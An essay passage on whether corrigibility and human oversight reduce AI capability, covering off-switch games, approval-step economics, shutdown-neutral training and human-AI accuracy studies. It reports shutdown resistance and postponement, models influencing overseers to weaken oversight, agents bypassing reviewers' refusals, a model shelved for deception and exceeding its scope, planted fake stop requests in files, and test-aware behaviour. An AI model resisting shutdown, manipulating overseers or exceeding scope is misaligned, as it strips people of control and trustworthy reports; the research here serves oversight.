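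Russell replied that the paperclip AI is certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out every better goal from the start. If the AI's final idea of human values were off by 0.1%, people might still get 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. He added that an AI that wanted to stay on and keep observing would still ask first, unless it was sure staying on was harmless.

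Yudkowsky answered that an agent can stop deferring once it expects that no further evidence is worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. He also thinks that any learning rule people can now write down would settle on values very far from human ones. According to the essay, the crux is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing would correct.

The results of Milli and colleagues partly support both sides. Some of their robots overrode sound orders because their models were missing features, as Yudkowsky would expect. But a simple check exposed the fault while the robot was still obeying. Neither result shows what would happen with a system much more capable than its designers.

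The objection applies only to deference that comes from uncertainty about what people want. Hudson's grid agent accepts a shutdown because its reward includes a small bonus for accepting, and learning more about people wouldn't remove the bonus. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines uncertainty with preferences that leave some outcomes unranked. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a human veto is only a disadvantage to an agent that regards its goal as settled and the veto as interference with no corrective value. The paper acknowledges that this argument fails for an agent that treats the veto as information about its goal.

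Deference that comes from accurate uncertainty doesn't reduce performance, and it fades as the machine improves. If people want the machine to keep deferring after that, they may have to give up some performance. By the machine's estimate, the loss would equal its autonomy advantage, but that estimate is only as good as the machine's model of people, which is what they want to be able to correct.

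### When each side knows something the other doesn't

These models assume that the person knows everything that matters about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files, and her AI assistant has code that works on only one version of her operating system, either the old or the new. She knows which version she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

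| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't tell her which code it has, she does best to refuse when her system is old and approve when it is new, which yields 1 on average. If it instead runs code for the old version without asking, and asks only about code for the new version, the average rises to 1.75. Code for the old version does little harm on the wrong system, and she still decides whether to run the dangerous code. Always asking therefore loses about 43% of the achievable value, although neither party makes a mistake.

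The loss would disappear if the assistant could tell her which code it had. She would then run the code only when it fitted her system, the average would be 2, and asking every time would be the best policy. Garber and colleagues prove a general version: whenever one party knows everything the other knows, that party can make all the decisions with no loss. An assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can therefore always defer. By the same theorem, the assistant never needs to ask if the person knows nothing that it doesn't.

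Between these extremes, giving the person slightly more information can, surprisingly, make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about both kinds of code when the person sees only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the full number, the best policy is to ask about the riskier kind and run the other without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Because the assistant asks only about the riskier code, she knows which kind it is, and the full number helps her make a better decision about it. Letting the assistant send one more type of message can also make it ask far less often.

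More information or communication never lowers the payoff if both sides use it as well as possible. But if the person ignores what she could infer from the assistant's decision to ask, extra information can make the pair do worse, and the assistant may then have an incentive to keep that information from her.

How often an assistant asks is therefore a poor guide to how well the arrangement works. These results still assume that feedback takes no time or effort, that there is only one decision, and that the person reasons correctly from what she knows.

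### Combining two judges

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that letting the more confident judge decide each case can make a human-AI pair less accurate than either judge alone. This can happen even when both judges are calibrated, meaning that of the cases a judge rates 80% likely to be true, 80% are true.

Here is an invented example in which a person and a machine each estimate the chance that a payment is fraudulent.

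| Person's estimate | Machine's estimate | Payments | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The person and the machine are both calibrated. Each gives an estimate of 80% for 50 payments, of which 40 are fraudulent, and 40% for the other 50, of which 20 are. If each calls a payment fraudulent when its estimate is above 50%, each is right about 70 of the 100 payments. They disagree about 20 payments, none of which is fraudulent. An estimate of 80% is further from 50% than one of 40%, so following the more confident judge means calling all 20 fraudulent, and the pair is right about only 60 payments. Averaging the two estimates gives 60% for each of the 20, which leads to the same mistakes.

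The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the judges' probabilities into a yes or a no. If such a rule is always at least as accurate as the less accurate judge, it must follow the same judge essentially every time, though it may switch to the other judge when that judge is completely certain. Even 95% confidence isn't enough, because a judge who is right 95% of the time overall may be wrong much more often when the other one disagrees.

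A record of how both judges have done in the past can solve this problem. Anyone who had seen the table would call a payment fraudulent only when both judges did, and would get 80 right. Combining judges can also help when their errors are independent, as in a jury vote, but a person and a machine looking at the same evidence may well make the same mistakes. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the authority and asking the other to override only obvious errors.

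The theorem shows that confidence scores alone cannot guarantee a good division of authority. Always giving the person the final say passes the test, but so does always giving it to the machine, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. The theorem doesn't show that sharing decisions usually fails. How often it fails depends on the task, and experiments on human-AI accuracy address that directly.

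### What an approval step is worth

The theorem counts every error equally, whereas approving a command that wipes a database is much worse than delaying a harmless one. A simple formula puts these costs in. The value of having a person approve an action, compared with letting the agent go ahead, is

V = p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c

where

- p is the chance that the action is bad
- h is the hit rate, the share of bad actions the reviewer stops
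- L is the loss averted by stopping a bad action
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of good actions the reviewer stops
- B is the value lost each time that happens
- c is the cost of one review, including the delay.

If V is negative, the approval step reduces capability by |V| per action. The off-switch example is a special case with p = 0.4, h = 1 − e, f = e, L = B = 10 and free reviews. The formula then gives V = 4 − 10e, which is zero at e = 0.4, as before.

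Take an agent that makes a serious mistake once in a thousand actions. The mistake costs £10,000, the reviewer wrongly blocks 3% of good actions at £5 each, and a review costs £1. These numbers are illustrative. With a hit rate of 0.9,

V = 0.001 × 0.9 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 0.03 × 5 − 1 ≈ 7.85

so each review is worth nearly £8. V stays positive until the hit rate falls to about 0.115. Even a reviewer who misses four bad actions out of five would be worth having, because the loss is so large compared with the price of a review.

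That conclusion depends on what the £5 stands for. If it is the cost of finding another way after an action is wrongly blocked, the calculation is right. But if it is the full value of a good action, the agent shouldn't be doing this work unsupervised, because it earns about £5 per action and loses £10 on average through its mistakes. The reviewer then has to do better than a ban on the whole activity, which requires a hit rate of about 0.62. The off-switch game includes the same comparison, because the robot can always switch itself off.

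If the agent is more reliable and makes a serious mistake only once in 10,000 actions, reviewing every action loses about 25p per action at a hit rate of 0.9, and even a perfect reviewer wouldn't save money. The developer could stop the reviews or choose more carefully which actions to review. Suppose an automatic filter selects 1% of actions, and these include 80% of the bad ones. Each selected action then has a 0.8% chance of being bad, and reviewing it is worth about £71. Averaged over all the agent's actions, that is a gain of 71p per action, compared with a loss of 25p when every action is reviewed.

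Corrigibility affects the hit rate in the formula, because a refusal prevents a loss only if the agent accepts it. If the agent bypassed half of the reviewer's refusals, the effective hit rate would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, but the reviews would cost the same.

The formula treats h as fixed, but the approval fatigue Mitchell and colleagues describe would make it fall as requests increase. In the first example, with one mistake per thousand actions, a reviewer who catches 90% of bad actions when she sees ten requests a day might catch only 10% when she sees a thousand. Each review would then lose about 15p instead of gaining £7.85. Judging whether a particular approval rule pays therefore requires the catch rates researchers have measured for people reviewing coding agents.

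## Whether training a model to accept correction weakens it

A corrigible agent could be weaker than other agents even if it never has to wait for approval. The training that made it willing to stop might also have made it worse at planning, reasoning or finishing its work.

### Restrictions on a planning system

The forum post *Paying the corrigibility tax* makes the most detailed case for a large loss of capability. It sketches a planning system with four parts. One lists the available actions (at first, anything a web browser can do), one predicts the state of the world after each action, one scores the predicted states, and one decides which branches to explore. The system searches the tree of possible futures until it finds a state with a high enough score. The post then works out what many of the principles in Yudkowsky's list for corrigible systems would require of this design. The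 table covers the ones most relevant to capability.

| Principle | Change to the planner | Loss named in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Settle for adequate solutions | Score outcomes roughly as pass or fail; find several different plans and pick one at random | Probably suits fewer kinds of task, or needs goals defined precisely in advance |
| Have few side effects | Block actions that would change the world too much, or leave it in a bad state if the system then halted | None, but the principle is hard to define |
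| Stay within approved subjects | Have a second model check each plan against a list | None |
| Don't model other minds in detail | Look for such models inside the system | A large penalty; may rule out the most capable models |
| Let operators do vital thinking | Suspend the rest of the search while they answer | None |
| Work on short-term effects | Left as an exercise | None |
| Let people switch it off | Left as an exercise | None |

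The writer concludes that the restricted system would be much less capable, but names a definite loss for only two of these principles. Others would plausibly reduce capability too. A planner that considers only the next day's effects can't design a five-year drug trial, and one that must avoid side effects can't build a dam. These limits reduce what the system may attempt even if nobody ever wants to stop it, and most of them go well beyond a willingness to accept correction.

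The writer names a loss for some principles, but not for willingness to be stopped. Some principles were left as exercises because they looked straightforward and others for lack of a good solution, and the writer doesn't say which were which. In this design, stopping the planner looks easy, because the search already halts everywhere once it finds a good enough state, and an off switch could trigger the same halt. Keeping the planner from interfering with the switch is harder. A planner that can predict someone pressing the switch will give higher scores to plans that prevent it, so the designer would have to exclude those plans. The loss would then be the difference between the best plan of all and the best plan that leaves the switch alone. That difference should be zero for most ordinary work, such as repairing a shop's payment software, which doesn't require disabling anyone's off switch.

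### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi's proposal in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes the priority explicit. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores:

α₁ × deference + α₂ × switch access + α₃ × truthfulness + α₄ × low impact + α₅ × task reward

The agent scores +1 for deference if it proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts unasked or switches itself off. The second score falls if the agent changes the chance that the off switch works. The agent scores +1 for truthfulness if everything it tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise. The fourth score falls the more an action changes what can still be achieved afterwards. The task reward lies between −B and B.

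The weights must be far enough apart that the lower terms combined can never outweigh deference. With B = 10, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. An agent that acts unasked loses 2 × 43 = 86 points on deference. It can't gain any on switch access, because waiting already gives the best possible score there. The most it could gain on the other terms is 44 on truthfulness, 21 on low impact and 20 on the task, for a total of 85, so the agent always waits.

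This ordering reduces reward when the reviewer is worse than the machine. In the earlier off-switch example, with a reviewer who errs one time in ten, Nayebi's rule would lower the more reliable robot's reward by half a point and raise the less reliable robot's by three points.

Ranking low impact above the task can also reduce task performance. An agent asked to free disk space might propose archiving old files, even if the owner would be better off deleting them. Requiring the agent to be truthful and to leave its off switch usable reduces its reward only where a lie or a broken switch would help with the task.

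Truthfulness can also recover some reward. In the earlier example of an assistant with code for one version of an operating system, always asking loses value only because the assistant can't say which code it has. Nayebi's agent can send messages. The truthfulness score doesn't require it to volunteer anything, but telling the user which code it has raises the task reward without lowering any other score, so an optimal agent would do it.

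The model includes no penalty for waiting, although its top-ranked score rewards the agent for waiting before every action. This makes an approval rule part of the agent's goals. In the earlier file clean-up, such an agent would be as slow as the one that needed approval for each step. We can therefore learn little from the proposal about how much a disposition to accept correction would weaken an agent by itself.

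Nayebi also proves that the agent brings a net benefit if the person switches it off whenever stopping would do better. Over many steps, this benefit is measured against shutting the agent down at the start. An agent could meet that standard and still achieve much less than one without the ranking.

### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Experiments on shutdown-neutral agents come closer to measuring the disposition alone. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, introduced the coin-collecting agents described earlier, which choose at random between short and long runs and then do as well as they can in a run of that length. The reward for each coin is

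λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current run, a counts the earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. λ is a constant below 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, runs can be either long or short, and the agent has chosen the long run four times in a row. On the fifth run, a perfect long run earns 0.9² = 0.81, while a perfect short run earns 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate, and its best policy is to pick each length half the time.

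The first experiment used a simple learning method and a single grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Using two standard training algorithms, they compared the neutral agents with ordinary agents, which were rewarded only for coins. On the new grids, the neutral agents scored 0.74 for usefulness with either algorithm, and the ordinary agents scored 0.67 and 0.64. The ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the neutral agents from memorising those grids. If so, the gain is a side effect of the method, and other ways of adding randomness might produce it too.

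Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the problem. This neutral model and an ordinarily trained copy both reached a perfect usefulness score, though the neutral model took much longer. When given a chance to influence a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight, the ordinary model did so on 91% of prompts and the neutral model on 47%.

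The usefulness score leaves out what the agent loses by choosing a short run, but the test prompts can be used to estimate that loss. The coin in the short run was worth 40 on average, and the coin in the long run was worth 48. The ordinary model chose the long run every time. The neutral model chose it on 436 of 1,000 prompts, which implies an average of about 43.5, or 9% less than the ordinary model. The gap between the coins was wider in the training prompts, where choosing each run half the time would lose about 21%.

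The same team later trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and offered them options that would postpone shutdown but lower their score for a run of any given length. The average probability of choosing such an option fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Llama also became reluctant to influence the timing of shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every length, which is a loss by the researchers' own measure.

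Thorstad argues that neutrality may restrict agents more than is needed to make them stop. A dog may prefer to eat what it has found and still drop it when its owner asks. Similarly, an agent could prefer a longer run and still prefer to stop when asked, partly because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm. Such an agent would also collect the distant coins.

The proposal's defenders worry about agents that don't care enough about the request. An agent that prefers to stay on has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. Cullen and colleagues also expect the everyday loss to shrink in more realistic settings, where shutdown can come at any time. In those settings, a neutral agent should plan as though it could not change its chance of being shut down, much as a person might plan a career without choosing when they will die. They have not yet tested how useful such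 an agent would be.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Larger studies have measured what models lose through safety training in general. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the "safety tax" on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. A model that solved 70 out of 100 problems before training and 63 afterwards would have a tax of 7 points. This definition allows a tax of zero, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats some loss as inevitable. It cites Lin and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. It also describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets. The dataset that made the model safer also reduced its general abilities more.

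Part of the loss may come from how developers prepare the training examples. They usually take the answers from another AI system or from human writers, so the training also pushes the model towards an unfamiliar style of reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote the examples to resemble the model's own output. Compared with ordinary training, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one dataset and 21.2% on another, without making the model less safe. The model lost more reasoning ability when the examples were further from its own style.

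These figures don't estimate how much capability a model loses when it is trained to accept correction, because the training they cover mostly teaches models to refuse harmful requests. A model could learn either behavior without the other. It could, for example, refuse every request for help with a weapon and still bypass a shutdown. Refusal training could also do damage that training to accept correction might not, such as teaching a model to abandon harmless problems that look dangerous. The finding about examples probably does apply to both kinds of training. If a developer taught a model to accept correction using text in an unfamiliar style, its reasoning might suffer even if accepting correction did no harm in itself.

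### Whether capable models comply

If high capability ruled out compliance, the strongest current models should resist shutdown most. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on recordings of agents doing software work. They cut off each recording partway through, inserted a request to stop, and observed the model's response. The model could check a digital signature to verify whether the request came from its trusted operator. The study used 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six kinds of request and ten positions for each, making 63,000 tests across the seven models.

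Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3% in any setting. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model (anybody can download and run it), had the highest rate, 11.7%.

Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller version in which the models had no way to check who had sent the request. In another test, they planted fake requests in files and query results that the agent read while working. The right response was to carry on with the task. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set of tasks with the most non-compliance.

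| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

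Without the signature check, models that readily obeyed real requests to stop tended to obey fake ones too. Indiscriminate deference therefore lets anyone who can get text into a file interrupt the work. Corrigibility requires an agent to accept correction only from authorised people, so recognising them is part of being corrigible, and it takes some skill. Without the check, Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests but also nearly a quarter of the real ones. When it could check the signature, it complied with every real request on these tasks.

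The models did not always comply with signed requests. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The models' stated reasons included putting the task first and having nearly finished it. About a fifth of the responses counted as non-compliant in those sessions were milder, with the model agreeing to stop but choosing the option to postpone.

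These rates may make the models look more compliant than they are, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Two other AI models, acting as judges, estimated the probability that each transcript was a test. Their estimates averaged 0.948 and 0.975 for the two sets of coding tasks and 0.788 for the developers' sessions. The experiment also measured only how models responded to requests they had received, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would have appeared fully compliant.

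Even so, the results are evidence against any strong claim that today's capable models cannot also be compliant. They don't show that training for compliance left capability intact, because GPT-5.6-Sol might have been slightly better at its work without whatever training made it stop. To find out, researchers would need to train one copy of a model to accept correction, give another copy the same amount of unrelated training, and compare them on the same tests of general ability. No published study appears to have done this. The shutdown-neutral experiments come closest, but they measured performance only on the kinds of small choice problems used in training.

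### Delay

*Paying the corrigibility tax* predicts delay as well as lost ability, since a corrigible system would probably take longer to build than an equally capable one without that feature. OpenAI's recent decisions show how such a delay can happen. The company had expected to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help, in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). In late September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which had fallen short on safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done.

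Training has slowed too. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and held back certain larger runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements. It restarted one large run on 28 August. OpenAI now requires models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them.

A delay leaves the model's abilities intact but keeps them from users for a time, so it should be counted separately from the capability tax. How much it matters depends on how long the developer takes to fix the problem and what people can use in the meantime. In this case, some of the behavior needed to pass the tests would also have helped make the product useful. Customers who want an agent to work with less supervision need it to stay within its instructions and report accurately, or they will spend the time they saved checking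 its work.

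## Accuracy when a human has the final say

Even a model that loses no ability by accepting correction will give worse results if the corrections are wrong. Researchers have measured this in experiments where an AI system usually gives advice and a person then decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and the AI did alone and together. The experiments gave 370 results because many tested several versions of a task.

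Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g to compare tasks with different scoring systems. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
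|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. The fourth row comes closest to measuring the capability lost when a human has the final say, because there the better of the two is the AI. It shows a medium-sized loss.

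In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, too few to establish a gain, but they were significantly better than the results from decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which people can leave to the AI. Supervising an agent can involve both kinds of task, as when a programmer writes code with an AI and also decides whether to accept or refuse its commands.

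In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The meta-analysis therefore can't show whether the same people would have done less harm if they had advised an AI that made the final decision.

### When overruling the AI pays

One experiment in the collection used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's accuracy alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

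Improving on the AI's accuracy by overruling it also gets harder as the AI improves. A review is either fake or genuine, so overruling the AI either corrects a mistake or creates one. An AI that is right 73% of the time gives about 2.7 right answers for every wrong one, so people improve on it only if their hit rate (the share of wrong answers they overrule) is more than 2.7 times their false-alarm rate (the share of right answers they overrule). Suppose they overrule it on 20 reviews out of 100 and are right about 8 of those 20. They correct 30% of its mistakes but reverse 16% of its right answers, a ratio of less than two, and accuracy falls from 73% to 69%.

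An AI that is right 95% of the time gives 19 correct answers for every error. To avoid lowering its accuracy, a human reviewer must therefore correct a share of its errors at least 19 times as large as the share of its correct answers they wrongly override. As in the off-switch game, a reviewer who improves a weak AI's results can worsen a strong one's.

### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments sorted or predicted things. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported in *AutoAnalysis* on generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35).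 Combinations did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. About 94% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the two reflects something other than sampling error, such as differences in tasks, participants and AI systems. Removing 8 outlying experiments out of 54 reduced the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. The gain over people alone may also be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

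The finding about dividing the work is exploratory, because the researchers tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Such findings can change from one analysis to the next. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people alone.

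AI agents also did nearly all the work of the 2026 review, from finding the papers to copying out the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A model from a different family checked further samples of 30 and agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are encouraging but small. But the general result doesn't depend on the automation, because the three researchers had already found the same pattern by hand.

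### How good advice gets lost

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the cause in an experiment with 227 radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. For some X-rays they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. The researchers scored the radiologists' estimates against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

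The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions closed about 18% of the gap between their estimates and the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate, and they took slightly longer. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. A formula that combined their unaided estimates with the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

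The advice helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists revised their estimates:

new log-odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × old log-odds

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the patient has the condition and the probability that she doesn't. A radiologist who used all the information correctly would have b = d = 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment, also found that people underweight AI advice.

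Radiologists who give the AI's prediction too little weight lose some of its benefit, but this alone can't make a reading worse, because they still adjust in the right direction. The harm came from counting the same evidence twice. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, even though it was based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 20% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts this patient's chance at 50%. The AI estimates 30% from the same image. If the AI's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, she should lower hers. But 30% is above the 20% for an average patient, so if she treats it as separate evidence, it seems to add to the concern. If she gives that evidence a weight of 0.26, she raises her estimate to about 53%.

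In 22.5% of the assessments, the AI's prediction supported one conclusion if treated as independent evidence and the opposite conclusion once the overlap was accounted for. Seeing the prediction increased the radiologists' error in these cases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the same mistake and finds that the amount of overlap helps determine whether advice improves or impairs a decision. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring concludes that a slightly weaker AI could make a better partner if its training used information the person doesn't already have.

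Individual results varied a lot around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI's help. Other people make the opposite mistake and follow an AI's wrong advice, which is called automation bias. The experiment used an algorithm from 2019 that was given only the image, so it is a better guide to how people combine evidence than to how today's best systems compare with radiologists.

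### Giving people fewer decisions

If people are bad at combining an AI's advice with their own judgment, a designer can let the AI decide some cases alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide the X-rays for one abnormality between radiologists and the AI, given how the radiologists had behaved. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, radiologists would read only about half the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. If they had combined the evidence correctly, the best division would have had them read many more cases with the AI's help.

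*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this kind of division directly. Members of the public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
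| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Giving people the final say on every statement was 2.6 points less accurate than the best arrangement. Showing them the AI's estimate on the statements they did decide made almost no difference. Their trust in the AI was about right, but they were overconfident in their own judgement. In the first round of the experiment, 29% of the statements that people rated as certainly false were true.

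Much of the loss therefore came from asking people about cases where the AI was already confident. Letting the AI decide those cases changes how people oversee it but doesn't make it less corrigible, because they could still stop it or reverse its decisions.

The benefit of involving people may not last, however. Agarwal and colleagues projected that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This assumes that people would respond to a probability from the new model as they had to the same probability from the old one.

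*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found a larger benefit, also with an AI that was more accurate than people overall. People and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

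When the researchers also showed people the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict, accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation made people rely on it too much. The 89.3% may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on the same sentences.

Under the no-free-lunch theorem described earlier, dividing cases by confidence is not guaranteed to work. Jain and colleagues could check that it worked because they had reliable labels for every sentence, but someone supervising an agent on unfamiliar work may not have such labels.

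### Whether people could learn to do better

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 meta-analysis is too pessimistic because most of its participants never had a chance to learn. They found that a typical study among its 74 had a single session, no practice and about 30 cases. Participants got the right answer after a case in only 10 studies. Without that feedback, people can't learn when they or the AI tend to be wrong.

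Conditions with feedback averaged g = 0.12 relative to the better of the human or the AI alone, and those without it averaged −0.17, although neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues think people need feedback to learn whether an AI's explanations indicate its accuracy.

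This justifies better experiments, but it is weak evidence that feedback solves the problem. The gain is based on only 24 results, and its plausible range is −0.18 to 0.48. No study compared the same task with and without feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Participants in the fact-checking experiment also gave their own judgement too much weight, even though they saw the right answer after every statement.

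Practice may also change which kind of help is useful. As participants in Jain and colleagues' study improved, the search evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful.

Over longer periods, people do change how they use AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was reliable, but they may also have been checking it less, since the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Patient deaths did not change, and the rejection rate can't show whether the radiologists or the tool were right when they disagreed.

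### What the experiments leave out

Most of these experiments count every mistake equally, which can understate the value of a human check when some mistakes do far more damage than others. Suppose an AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and one does 1,000 units of damage while the others do one unit each. A human reviewer adds 20 ordinary mistakes but has a 50% chance of preventing the most damaging one. Accuracy falls from 95% to about 93%, but expected damage falls by nearly half, from 1,049 units to 569. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about diagnosis and bail decisions, where it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

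The experiments don't show whether people would catch a rare, disastrous error. A session of 30 cases has only a 3% chance of including a mistake that happens once in a thousand cases. So the measured losses are good evidence about ordinary errors, but little evidence about the errors that most often motivate human oversight.

The person and the AI in these studies are also trying to answer the same question, and the experimenter knows the answer. People who want AI systems to be corrigible are partly worried about a system that pursues the wrong goal and might tailor its advice to keep them from interfering. A radiologist who ignores a sound prediction makes the diagnosis less accurate, but a manager makes no mistake by stopping an agent from breaking the law to cut costs, however well the plan would have worked. The "AI alone" baseline is a fair comparison only when people would be content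 with the AI's goal.

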